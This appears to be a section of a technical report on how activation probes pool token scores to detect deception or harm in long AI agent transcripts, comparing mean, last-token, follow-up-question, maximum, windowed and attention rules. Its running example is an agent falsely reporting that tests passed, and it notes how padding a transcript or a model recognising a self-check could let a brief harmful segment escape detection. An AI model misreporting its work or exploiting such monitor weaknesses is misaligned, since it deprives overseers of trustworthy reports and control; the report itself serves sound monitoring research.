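A probe can avoid averaging by reading only the last token's activation. The language model then does the pooling, because at each attention layer the last token receives a weighted sum of information from the tokens before it, with weights that depend on their content. In a mean over 10,000 tokens, the 40 tokens in the false report get 0.4% of the total weight. An attention head that responds to claims about test results could give them half of its total weight by weighting each one 249 times as heavily as an ordinary token.

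The final token's activation can also combine facts that averaging separate scores would not connect, such as a claim that the tests passed and the fact that no tests were run before that claim.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared the two approaches on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Averaging the activations, after scaling each to the same norm, gave substantially worse results than using only the last token's activation. The texts were short compared with agent runs, so these results provide little evidence of how either method would perform at 10,000 tokens.

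However, a model computes its final activation to predict the next token, not to record everything that happened. After the payment program's agent has signed off, the next token may not depend on whether the tests ran. The final activation also has the same number of entries after a million tokens as after ten, so it can't preserve every detail. For it to reflect a brief segment, some attention head has to pick out the relevant passage, or the activation at an intermediate token has to contain a summary of it already.

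### Asking about honesty first

One remedy is to add a question such as "Was your last response deceptive?" to the transcript, so that the next token depends on the misbehaviour. The probe then reads the activations on the question or its answer. Apollo Research tried this with the answer "No" already filled in, and the probe distinguished deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly.

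Tillman and Mossing found that adding a question helped most when training examples were scarce. They suggest that the question prompts the model to gather the relevant information at the final token. One of their comparisons supports this, since putting the question only after the passage worked almost as well as putting it both before and after. A question after the passage can't change the passage's activations, so nearly all of the benefit must arise when the model processes the question itself.

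A monitor can process a long transcript once and then append several short questions separately, such as one about violence and another about fraud, without reprocessing the transcript each time. But Tillman and Mossing warn that a model asked about its own misconduct might recognise the check and hide the evidence. Probing only the original transcript avoids giving the model that cue.

Cooney and colleagues built a probe for this kind of reading. They told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They asked which country a city is in, followed by "Did you lie in the last message?", and trained the probe on the activation at the yes-or-no answer. Because the models confess to some lies and deny others, the probe can't succeed just by detecting whether the answer is yes or no.

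On prompted lies across many models, the follow-up probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.82, slightly below the averaging probe's 0.84. But when a prompt told the model the user's gender and ordered it to deny knowing, the follow-up probe scored 0.85 and the averaging probe 0.50. On models *trained* to lie, the follow-up probe's median was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for averaging. The two probes had different training data as well as different pooling rules, so the follow-up question may not explain all of the difference in their scores.

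Moustafa and colleagues got much worse results with a follow-up question, where their transferred probe had an average AUROC of 0.41. When they trained a new probe on half of the follow-up activations from each test dataset and tested it on the other half, the average was 0.93. The final activations therefore contained information that separated the lies from the honest answers, but the transferred probe missed it. Some of that information may have nothing to do with lying. In one dataset the lies are all denials of knowledge, so a new probe could do well by recognising denials.

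### How far the question reaches back

In an agent run, the harmful or deceptive act may come many steps before the follow-up question. In their agent tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues count every step after an agent's first step towards a hidden task as positive, including steps that are innocent in themselves. A probe can reliably classify those innocent steps only if the activations on the follow-up question carry information from earlier steps. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, flagged 73% of the positive steps. That figure isn't a direct measure of how long the evidence survives, because it combines steps taken just after the hidden task began with much later ones, and many of the later steps continue the hidden task.

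Probes did much worse on smaller models. On the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the best probe caught only 14% of positive steps at the same false-positive rate. The smallest model was also the most sensitive to wording. Its AUROC could change by 0.33 depending on which of three questions the monitor used, compared with at most 0.06 for versions with 9 billion parameters or more.

The last token of the answer isn't always the best place to probe. On Kimi K3, another large open model, linear probes on that token had an AUROC of 0.89, while two probes that used all the tokens of the question and answer reached 0.98. At a 1% false positive rate, the linear probes caught 16.4% of positive steps and the better multi-token probe caught 64.5%. One of the multi-token probes averages activations and also measures how they vary together across tokens. Averaging does no harm here because the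 question and answer stay the same length however long the transcript becomes. But on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probes caught 45.6% of positive steps and the multi-token probes only about 30%.

More text before the question can obscure the evidence or add to it. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually removed the agent's earlier reasoning before asking. When they kept it for Nano, the smallest Nemotron-3 model, the AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.17, in some cases to chance. For Ultra, the largest, it changed by less than 0.02. The added length may not be the only reason for Nano's drop, since just 5.5% of the probes' training examples contained reasoning. In a separate test, where a hint led models to give an answer they didn't believe, keeping the reasoning improved every probe on the Nemotron-3 models and Kimi K3.

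## Maximum, top-k and rolling-window scores: how false alarms grow with length

The false report raises the payment program's mean score by only 0.016, yet its 40 tokens have nearly all of the transcript's highest scores. A pooling rule that uses only high scores avoids dilution because it leaves out ordinary tokens with low scores. But any ordinary token can score high by accident, and a long transcript has more ordinary tokens.

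### How the rules work

The simplest rule is the maximum. For token scores s_1, …, s_n, the transcript score is

S = max(s_1, …, s_n)

The *top-k mean* averages the k highest scores. If t_1 is the highest score, t_2 the second highest and so on, then

S = (t_1 + … + t_k) / k

These k tokens can lie anywhere in the transcript. The *rolling-window maximum* uses neighbouring tokens instead. It averages the scores in every run of w consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

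S = max over i of (s_i + … + s_{i+w−1}) / w

McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens, and Jiang and colleagues used 32. Kramár and colleagues used 10, with learned weights for the tokens in each window.

Anthropic introduced a rule based on an *exponential moving average*, which updates a running score at each token and keeps the highest value it reaches:

e_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·e_{j−1}, starting from e_0 = 0

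S = max(e_1, …, e_n)

Kramár and colleagues used α = 0.5, which gives the newest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If token scores are independent, the running score is about as noisy as a plain average of (2 − α)/α tokens, which is 3 tokens for α = 0.5 and 19 for α = 0.1. The monitor needs to store only the latest running score and the highest so far, which is convenient while a model is still writing.

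*MultiMax*, from Kramár and colleagues, takes several maxima. A small neural network first turns each token's activation into a new vector y_j. The probe then scores these vectors with H separate sets of weights v_1, …, v_H, called heads, takes the highest score for each head and adds them up:

S = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

One head might respond to claims of success and another to skipped commands, so the sum of their scores can combine evidence from tokens thousands of positions apart. The sum can still be high without both kinds of evidence, because a very high score from one head can offset a low score from the other.

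Confusingly, Jiang and colleagues also use "MultiMax" for their average of the eight highest token scores, which is a top-k mean with k = 8 in this report's terms.

A designer can also build a maximum into a monitor unintentionally. If the monitor checks a running score after every token and acts the first time the score crosses a threshold, whether it acts depends on the highest value the score reaches, even if the score is itself an average.

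### The highest score in the running example

If the payment program's ordinary tokens had independent scores following a bell curve, the highest of 10,000 would average about 3.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 between transcripts. The false report has only 40 tokens, but their scores average 4 and the highest is about 6.2, more than 2 points above the maximum expected from honest work.

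The variation that all tokens in a transcript share, with a standard deviation of 0.2, was much larger than the false report's effect on the mean. It matters much less for the maximum, because it shifts the highest score up or down by about 0.2, which is small compared with the gap of 2.3. The maximum would rank a transcript with the false report above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, compared with 52% for the mean (an AUROC of 0.52).

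### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose that each ordinary token has a probability p of exceeding the threshold. One token stays below it with probability 1 − p, and if the tokens are independent, all n stay below it with probability (1 − p)^n. A transcript with no misbehaviour therefore raises a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 1% for 10,000 tokens and 63% for a million. As long as np stays small, the probability is close to np, so a transcript ten times as long is almost ten times as likely to cause a false alarm.

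The operator can prevent this by raising the threshold for longer transcripts. To keep the false-positive rate at a target a, the threshold must be high enough that p is roughly a/n. The table applies this to the running example, again with independent scores and without the shared variation. The last column is for a shorter, three-token lie, such as "all tests passed", whose scores also average 4.

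| Tokens in transcript | False alarms at a fixed threshold of 4.75 | Threshold for 1% false alarms | 40-token report caught at that threshold | 3-token lie caught at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.26 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 4.75 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 5.20 | 99% | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 5.61 | 89% | 15% |

The threshold rises slowly with length because the tail of a bell curve falls off very fast. Real probe scores may have heavier tails, with more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, in which case the threshold would have to rise faster and more segments would fall below it. With averaging, the detection rate at 100,000 tokens is barely above the false-alarm rate.

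### What correlation changes

Tokens in a transcript share a subject, and neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so tokens do not exceed a threshold independently. Without independence, we know only that the transcript's false-alarm probability lies between p and np. The average number of falsely flagged tokens is still np, but they tend to occur together.

If false tokens come in runs of 20 and the overall rate is still one false token per million, a million-token transcript contains 0.05 runs on average. Its chance of a false alarm is then about 5%, compared with 63% if false tokens occurred independently.

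False tokens may also be concentrated in certain transcripts. For example, they might all come from the 1% of transcripts that discuss dangerous pathogens, where p is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. At 10,000 tokens, 63% of those transcripts raise a false alarm, which is 0.6% of all transcripts. At a million tokens, practically all of them do, and the overall rate levels off at 1%. That is much lower than the 63% expected if p were one in a million in every transcript, but biologists who discuss these pathogens would set off the alarm nearly every time.

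Correlation can therefore make the formula greatly overestimate the false-alarm rate. The formula can also underestimate the rate, because it assumes that p stays the same as a transcript grows. A probe trained on short texts may give higher scores to activations that follow hundreds of thousands of tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, and one version of MultiMax wrongly flagged 82% of very long benign prompts.

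### Thresholds that depend on length

Averages need the opposite correction from maxima. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), on detecting AI-written text, gives a threshold for detectors that average token scores:

τ_n = μ_0 + z·σ_0 / √(ρn)

μ_0 and σ_0 are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of human-written tokens, z sets the false-positive rate, and ρn acts as the effective number of independent tokens. The threshold's margin above μ_0 shrinks as the text gets longer, because an average over more tokens varies less. Under this formula, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts at 200 tokens would wrongly flag 36% at 10 tokens. A fixed threshold on an average therefore produces more false alarms on short texts, the opposite of what happens with a maximum.

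The paper also allows μ_0 to change with length, which is a good reason not to rely on a formula alone. An operator can instead group ordinary transcripts by length and set each group's threshold from its observed transcript scores. For the longest transcripts, this requires processing a lot of text. A thousand transcripts of a million tokens each contain a billion tokens, and at a 1% false-positive rate only ten transcripts would score above the threshold.

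Length-dependent thresholds also let attackers benefit from padding. Adding 990,000 harmless tokens to a 10,000-token conversation raises the threshold in the running example from 4.75 to 5.61. The padding no longer dilutes the harmful segment, but the higher threshold still makes a brief segment easier to miss.

Another option is to keep one threshold and count false alarms per million tokens. If p is one in a million, a hundred transcripts of 10,000 tokens and a single transcript of a million tokens both contain one falsely flagged token on average, so reviewers have about the same amount of work. The growth with length is a much bigger problem if a single alarm blocks a conversation or stops an agent, because almost every sufficiently long task would then fail.

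### Choosing the window and k

Averaging scores over a window reduces the effect of isolated spikes. Suppose the word "bypass" in an honest code comment gets a score of 8. With maximum scoring, this token outranks the entire false report. But a 10-token window that contains it averages only 0.8 if the other tokens average 0. That is below the highest window average in an ordinary transcript, which is about 1.2. Any window inside the false report still averages 4.

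The same averaging hides a genuine three-token lie. A window of 10 that contains all three tokens averages 3 × 4/10 = 1.2, about the same as the best window in an ordinary transcript. In general, if a segment has m tokens, the window that best covers it stands out by

4 · min(m, w) / √w

standard deviations of an ordinary window average, if scores are independent.

| Window | 3-token lie | 40-token report |
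|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| 40 | 1.9 | 25.3 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 11.3 |

In 10,000-token transcripts, a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations keeps false alarms at or below 1% for any of these widths. A 3-token window would usually catch the short lie, but a 40-token window would almost always miss it.

A window works best when it is as long as the segment, but nobody knows that length in advance. One could run several widths at once and give each a share of the permitted false alarms. Very wide windows gain less than the table suggests, because widening a window doesn't reduce the variation of 0.2 that all tokens in a transcript share. Above about 25 tokens, this shared variation is larger than the noise in the window's average.

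Choosing k involves a similar compromise. In an ordinary 10,000-token transcript, the eight highest scores average about 3.4. One harmless spike of 8 raises this average to 4.0, and the false report raises it to 5.4. The three-token lie raises it to about 3.7, because most of the eight scores still come from ordinary tokens. A top-8 mean would rank the harmless spike above the lie. If k is a fixed share of the transcript, such as the top 1%, a segment of a given length is again diluted in longer transcripts, because k grows and more ordinary tokens enter the average.

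### Results on shorter texts

Rules that use only the highest scores don't always work best. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules on conversations of at most 4,000 tokens, and both the maximum and the rolling-window maximum did worse than the mean. They think this is because nearly every token can help show whether a conversation is high-stakes. The two rules came close to the best rule only on a set of medical dialogues, where the label may depend on specific words.

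Jiang and colleagues found small differences in the other direction. On coding turns of up to 600 tokens, their top-8 mean reached an AUROC of 0.987 within the same programming problem, compared with 0.983 for the rolling-window maximum and 0.974 for a learned mean.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, provides the clearest evidence for using a maximum. Its detector takes the highest value of each learned feature across an answer's tokens, then classifies the result, much as each head in MultiMax can draw on a different token. On long factual answers, it had the highest average AUROC in all six conditions. On one model, Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the token limit rose from 256 to 1,024.

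The prompts and the share of wrong answers also differed between the two limits, so length may not explain the whole increase. On the 70-billion-parameter model at 1,024 tokens, pooling token scores instead of features gave nearly the same AUROC, 0.783 against 0.788. Each AUROC compares answers written under the same limit, so these results don't show how a fixed threshold would perform on much longer text.

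### Asking several windows to agree

He and colleagues argue that existing probes depend too much on a few high-scoring keywords. In one of their examples, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds believable as the name of a fictional disease, and Anthropic's SWiM (sliding-window mean) probe classifies the question as harmful. The probe averages 16 tokens at a time, and its training concentrates on the highest-scoring windows. Such false alarms persisted even with plenty of benign scientific text in the training data, so He and colleagues partly blame the pooling rule.

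Their probe keeps the 16-token windows but trains on the average of the eight highest window scores. A second change adds a penalty for uneven scores. If z_t is the average of the window ending at token t, and p_t = sigmoid(z_t/2) gives high-scoring windows more weight, the penalty is

Σ p_t (z_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

where μ is the weighted mean of the window scores. A sharp spike in an otherwise quiet text makes the penalty large. He and colleagues multiply it by 0.01 and apply it only to benign examples, because a harmful conversation may legitimately have several separate peaks.

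They tested the method mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One biology test mixed about 7,000 attacks with 11,000 ordinary chats, and the other used Bio-Conv, an in-house collection of harmful and legitimate conversations about biology. The chemistry test combined 895 attacks with benign questions from chat logs, exams and research datasets. They also used the six general high-stakes datasets of McKenzie and colleagues. The baselines were mean, softmax (an average weighted towards high scores), attention and rolling-window attention probes, SWiM, and a fine-tuned language model.

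The headline result is a 35.55% gain in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. This very probably means 35.55 percentage points over SWiM, although the abstract's phrase "relative to strong streaming baselines" makes it sound like a proportional increase. Alongside that figure, the paper's introduction reports a 16.80% gain in a version of the AUROC that emphasises false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. On Llama, this measure rose from 65.35% to 82.15% in the biology tests, which is a gain of exactly 16.80 percentage points, or about 26% as a proportion.

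Most of this gain came from the top-8 rule, which reached 78.83% without the penalty. The gain varied widely across tests. On Qwen, the new probe beat SWiM by about 7 points on the attacks mixed with ordinary chats and by about 32 on Bio-Conv. In chemistry, the average gain on the three models was only 1.7 to 2.8 points. Switching from the residual stream to the feed-forward blocks' output improved the chemistry results by 6.6 to 12 points, so the choice of activations mattered more there than the pooling rule.

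The most direct test of the keyword complaint used 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, written around 64 alarming biological terms. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the main tests. The new probe beat SWiM modestly, by 1.53 AUROC points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen, but another probe did better on both models. The new probe still flagged players' requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

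The advantage nearly disappeared on the general high-stakes texts. Averaged over the six datasets on Llama, the new probe scored 66.5% and SWiM 65.9%, while a plain mean scored 67.1% and an attention probe 69.7%. He and colleagues point to the loose definition of "high-stakes" and to the length of the texts, about 300 tokens compared with 3,000 in the biology and chemistry tests. Dilution is mild at 300 tokens, so a rule designed to find a concentrated passage helps less.

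Requiring eight supporting windows makes little difference to the detection of very brief segments, because the windows overlap so heavily. A single token lies in 16 windows, and a segment of up to nine tokens lies entirely within at least eight, so the average score of its eight best windows is expected to be as high as the score of any one window that contains it. The expected loss from averaging eight windows instead of using the best one is greatest for a 16-token segment, at one-eighth, and disappears from 23 tokens upwards.

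Most of the loss comes from the 16-token average, which reduces a three-token lie with a mean score of 4 to 0.75. At test time, He et al. replace the top-8 rule with a moving average of the window scores that gives the newest score a weight of 0.1. This lowers the lie's peak further, to about 0.6, while the 40-token report still reaches about 3.9.

One high-scoring keyword can raise the scores of all eight overlapping windows at once, which also undermines the explanation He and colleagues give for their improvement. SWiM already averages over 16 tokens, so the gain over it may come from how the new loss spreads training across windows.

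He and colleagues don't test how their results change as the harmful segment gets shorter. They note that most tokens in a harmful conversation are benign, but don't measure how long the harmful passages are. Their results get steadily worse as the weight on the newest window rises from 0.1 to 0.7, which shortens the moving average's memory. The harm in their test conversations therefore probably lasts for dozens of tokens, like the false report, rather than three.

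## Learned attention over tokens

The mean, the maximum and the windowed rules all fix in advance how a token's score affects the transcript score, so the designer has to guess whether the evidence will be spread out or concentrated, and how long any concentrated stretch will be. An *attention probe* instead learns from the training labels how much weight to give each token. In the running example, it could learn to give the 40 tokens of the false report far more than 0.4% of the total weight.

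### Weighted averages of a bag

The method comes from multiple-instance learning. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, objected that the mean and the maximum can't adapt to the task. They proposed a weighted average in which a small neural network computes the weights. If h_1, …, h_K are the vectors of a bag's K instances, the vector for the whole bag is

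z = Σ_k a_k h_k

with weights

a_k = exp(w·tanh(V h_k)) / Σ_j exp(w·tanh(V h_j))

Training sets the matrix V and the vector w, and the function tanh maps each entry of V h_k to a value between −1 and 1. The quantity w·tanh(V h_k) is the instance's *attention logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Ilse and colleagues fix this total so that the result doesn't depend on the size of the bag. A final classifier converts z into a probability that the bag is positive, and gradient descent can train the whole system from bag labels alone.

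They also worried that tanh is almost a straight line near zero, which limits what the network can express. Their *gated* variant multiplies it, entry by entry, by a second learned function with values between 0 and 1:

a_k ∝ exp(w·[tanh(V h_k) ⊙ sigmoid(U h_k)])

The sigmoid can switch an entry off when it is irrelevant.

In one test, the bags held handwritten digits and counted as positive if any digit was a 9. Attention did much better than the other methods with few training bags, but with enough of them all the neural networks performed about equally well. On 100 images of colon tissue, attention reached an AUROC of 0.968, compared with 0.940 for averaging the vectors of the image patches and 0.918 for taking their maxima. On 58 images of breast tissue, plain attention scored 0.775, the gated variant 0.799 and averaging 0.796. Each breast image had at most 672 patches and the digit bags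 averaged at most 100 digits, so these bags were far smaller than an agent's transcript.

### The attention probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, applied a simpler version to language-model activations. Their probe has a *query vector* q and a *value vector* v:

S = Σ_j a_j (v·x_j), where a_j = exp(q·x_j) / Σ_i exp(q·x_i)

The product v·x_j is an ordinary linear token score, and q determines how much that score counts. This is the same construction as the weighted bag, because, as with the plain mean, the order of pooling and scoring makes no difference:

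v·(Σ_j a_j x_j) = Σ_j a_j (v·x_j)

The main difference is that the logit is the dot product q·x_j, with no tanh layer. If q is zero, all the weights are equal and the probe becomes a mean-pooled linear probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues used attention probes to strengthen the baseline for testing sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. On 60 datasets, probes that used each feature's maximum across tokens beat last-token probes on ordinary activations 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers added attention probes to the baselines and let both sides choose between pooled and last-token versions.

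A probe can have several heads, each with its own query and value vectors. As in MultiMax, Kramár and colleagues first turn each activation into a vector y_j with a small neural network. They then add up the heads:

S = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j)(v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ]

Each head's weights sum to 1 separately, so different heads can concentrate on different kinds of evidence.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested attention probes with one, two and eight heads on two small Gemma models. On a collection of text-classification tasks that included jailbreaks, news topics and product reviews, eight-head probes usually beat mean pooling, while single-head probes had mixed results. On a second collection, Neurons In A Haystack, last-token probes and even single-head attention probes beat mean pooling, but eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. EleutherAI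 concludes that attention mostly performs about as well as whichever simple rule suits the dataset, which is still useful to a developer who doesn't know which rule that will be. The choice of optimiser also affected the comparison. EleutherAI trained the attention probes with AdamW, but mean probes did better with LBFGS than with AdamW.

EleutherAI's design includes a position bias, which adds a learned constant times the token's position to each token's logit. A head with a very strong bias would reproduce a last-token probe exactly, so the disappointing results on the second collection must come from training rather than from a limit on what the probe can represent.

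A position bias can also have a much larger effect on longer texts. Suppose it is 0.001 per token. Over 200 tokens, it changes the relative weights by at most 22%. In a 10,000-token transcript, it reduces the weight of a token 5,000 positions from the end by a factor of about 148 relative to the last token. A bias that hardly mattered on short training texts would then leave a false report in the middle of a long transcript with almost no weight.

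### Updating the score token by token

Attention inside a language model compares each token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. An attention probe uses the same query for every token, and Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only a constant amount of work per new token. For each head, the monitor keeps a running numerator N and a running denominator Z:

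N_j = N_{j−1} + exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j)

Z_j = Z_{j−1} + exp(q·y_j)

The head's current output is A_j = N_j / Z_j, and the monitor can then discard the activation. Because exponentials can become too large for a computer to store, Kramár and colleagues keep A and the logarithm of Z instead, and write the update as

A_j = A_{j−1} + β_j (v·y_j − A_{j−1}), where β_j = exp(q·y_j) / Z_j

This has the same form as the exponential moving average, except that the weight of the newest token isn't constant. Z grows with every token, so later tokens move the output less. Suppose tokens in the false report have a logit of 5 and all other tokens have 0. The report's first token would get 60% of the weight if it were the 100th token of the transcript, but only 1.5% if it were the 10,000th.

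The segment's share of the weight also falls after the segment ends. In the running example, the false report holds 54% of the weight just after the agent writes it and 37% by the end of the transcript. A monitor that records the highest value of A would therefore get stronger evidence than one that waits for the final score. But taking a maximum over time adds false alarms, and the running score is noisiest at the start, when only a few tokens share the weight.

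The shortcut depends on the fixed query. It doesn't extend to probes that stack several layers of attention.

### Why softmax weights still dilute

Suppose that m positive tokens have logits g higher than those of the other n − m tokens. If the ordinary logits are 0, the positive tokens' share of the weight is

P = m·e^g / (m·e^g + n − m)

For the false report, m = 40 and g = 5, so the numerator is 40 × 148.4, or about 5,940. It stays the same as the transcript gets longer, while the denominator grows with every ordinary token. The table uses the running example's token scores, which average 4 in the report and 0 elsewhere.

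| Tokens in transcript | Report's share of the weight | Rise in transcript score | Logit gap needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86% | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 5.6% | 0.22 | 7.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 0.024 | 10.1 |

At 10,000 tokens, learned attention gives a rise of 1.5, more than seven times the standard deviation of 0.2 among ordinary transcripts. Plain averaging gave a rise of only 0.016. At 100,000 tokens, the rise from learned attention is about one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of about 0.79 and catches 11% of transcripts containing a harmful or deceptive segment at a 1% false-positive rate. At a million tokens, the AUROC is 0.53.

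With an attention-score gap g of 5, each token in the report gets as much weight as 148 ordinary tokens. The report's share of the total weight then falls to 0.4% at about 1.5 million tokens, compared with 10,000 tokens under plain averaging. Attention therefore doesn't prevent dilution, but it allows the transcript to be about e^g times longer before the report's share falls to the same level.

Solving the formula for the gap gives

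g = ln[(n − m)/m] + ln[P/(1 − P)]

To keep P constant, the gap must grow with the logarithm of the transcript's length, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase. A three-token lie needs a gap about 2.6 larger than the 40-token report does. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement for attention inside language models.

A trained probe can't meet this requirement indefinitely, because its query vector is fixed. The logit q·x is at most the length of q times the length of x, so bounded activations give bounded logits. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that with bounded logits, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In its experiment, the weights of an attention head trained on sets of at most 16 items became more even as the sets grew. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026)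 obtains a similar result from limits on vector lengths, but notes that the result doesn't describe every trained language model, since a model's logit gap may change with the length of the text.

Spreading the weights thinly isn't always harmful. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that if the irrelevant tokens contribute nothing to the weighted sum, a later normalisation step can restore the relevant signal to its full size. The attention probe has no such step after pooling, and an operator compares its score directly with a threshold. Rescaling wouldn't help in the running example either, because the ordinary tokens' scores vary together from one transcript to the next, and rescaling would amplify that variation along with the signal.

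The calculation also assumes that no ordinary token has a high logit. A single honest token with a logit of 10 would get almost four times as much weight as the entire false report. If that token's score were 0, the rise at 10,000 tokens would fall from 1.5 to about 0.6. McKenzie and colleagues show this kind of failure in a short text. Their probe gave the word "jammer" a high-stakes score but put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes", so it classified the request as low-stakes.

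### Sharper weights

One remedy is to multiply all the logits by a constant before the softmax. Doubling them widens the gap from 5 to 10 and raises the report's share at a million tokens from 0.6% to 47%. But with a constant multiplier the problem returns in longer transcripts, so some researchers make the multiplier grow with length.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies each logit by s·ln n, where s is learned. The positive tokens' share becomes

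P = m·n^(sg) / (m·n^(sg) + n − m)

If sg is at least 1, the numerator grows at least as fast as the number of ordinary tokens, so the share doesn't shrink. If sg is less than 1, the share still shrinks, but more slowly. If s is set so that the gap is 5 at 10,000 tokens, sg is about 0.54 and the gap rises to 7.5 at a million tokens. The report's share there is 6.7%, compared with 0.6% if the gap stayed at 5, but this is still far below the 37% at 10,000 tokens.

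*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with entmax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. Adding tokens that get zero weight doesn't change the other tokens' weights, so those weights can stay the same at any length. In the simplified example, the 40 tokens would keep all of the weight. But as a real transcript gets longer, more ordinary tokens would have high logits by chance, and some of those would get weight too.

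As the multiplier grows without limit, the softmax approaches selecting only the token with the highest logit. MultiMax also takes a maximum and uses no query vectors. This avoids dilution but, as with any maximum, produces more false alarms as transcripts get longer.

The learned weights in Kramár and colleagues' ten-token rolling windows are also attention weights. The softmax in each window covers only its ten tokens, so text elsewhere in the transcript can't reduce these weights.

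### Where attention does well

Besides the mean, the maximum and the rolling-window maximum, McKenzie and colleagues' comparison of six pooling rules included attention, the last token and a "softmax" rule that weights each token by its own score. The researchers trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts of roughly 20 to 200 words and tested them on six datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Test examples |
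|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations involving harm to others | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Various kinds of stakes | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic examples of tool use | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical texts | 604 |
| Mental Health | Psychological and political stakes | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Medical dialogues | 86 |

Attention, softmax and the mean were the best rules, and the last token was consistently poor. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, so McKenzie and colleagues used it for most later experiments. On the test data it averaged 0.916, slightly below softmax. The mean did best with little training data, but attention and softmax overtook it with more.

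The good result for softmax provides little evidence about sharp weighting. Its weights are proportional to exp(s_j/5), so a token that scores 4 higher than another gets only 2.2 times the weight. In the running example, the false report would get 0.9% of the total weight, compared with 0.4% under the mean. McKenzie and colleagues also suspect that nearly every token in their texts helps to show the stakes. If so, the texts contained little evidence concentrated in short segments for attention to find. They did notice a small version of the problem, since the probe's score could fall when a request for a Barcelona itinerary came before a request for instructions for harassing people.

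Learned attention also performed best of the four safety probe designs compared in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), which studies systems where a probe decides which cases to send to a stronger monitor. The other three designs were mean pooling, softmax weighting of token scores, and a neural network on the mean activation.

Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on twelve public datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, covering truthfulness, ethics and news topics. The training and test texts came from the same distribution, whereas the cyberattack tests deliberately differed from the training data. The researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds on activations from Gemma 2 9B. The median AUROC was 0.975 for the attention probe and 0.944 for logistic regression in the written summary, but 0.983 and 0.951 in the accompanying table, possibly because the table lists only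 nine datasets. In both, the attention probe scored slightly higher than the variants that use MultiMax.

Attention had its biggest advantage on a test of commonsense morality, where it scored 0.94 and logistic regression scored 0.83. Kantamneni and colleagues had reached 0.86 on the same test, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that the neural network in front of their attention heads may explain the difference. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median of only 0.814 across the datasets, far below the earlier logistic regression. They attribute this to training settings chosen for larger probes. A poorly trained linear baseline could therefore make attention look much better than it is.

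### A gated classifier for text and images

Li and Zhan use the gated variant in OutGuard, a detector of harmful responses from models that accept both text and images. OutGuard treats each response as a bag of token activations and applies a separate gated-attention classifier to each layer. It keeps the classifiers that do well on validation data and combines their votes.

The training loss adds two terms to the usual classification loss. The first is the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ a_j ln a_j, which is largest when all the weights are equal, so penalising it favours concentrated weights. The second is a contrastive term that treats the tokens with the most attention as key tokens, pulls the representations of their activations together and pushes them away from those of the remaining tokens.

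With LLaVA 1.6, OutGuard had an AUROC of 0.973 on the main test set and 0.943 on datasets it had not trained on. With Qwen 3.5, the figures were 0.994 and 0.939. The strongest competing method, retrained on the same data, scored 0.947 and 0.831 with LLaVA, and 0.903 and 0.689 with Qwen. But OutGuard refused many harmless questions that sound dangerous, 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen.

When Li and Zhan removed the gate, the entropy term or the contrastive term, one at a time, no layer's classifier passed the selection threshold, so the detector had no classifiers left to combine in a vote. They assigned these versions the worst possible result and call all three components essential.

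This overstates what the ablations can show, because a layer that narrowly misses the threshold counts the same as one that has learned nothing. The selection score also depends on how confident the probabilities are, as well as on whether the ranking is correct. With a decision threshold of 0.5, a classifier that gave every harmful response a probability of 0.85 and every safe one 0.1 would separate them perfectly, but its selection score would be 0.85, below the required 0.9. Removing the attention mechanism made the results worse but still left usable layers, so the experiment doesn't show that attention was decisive.

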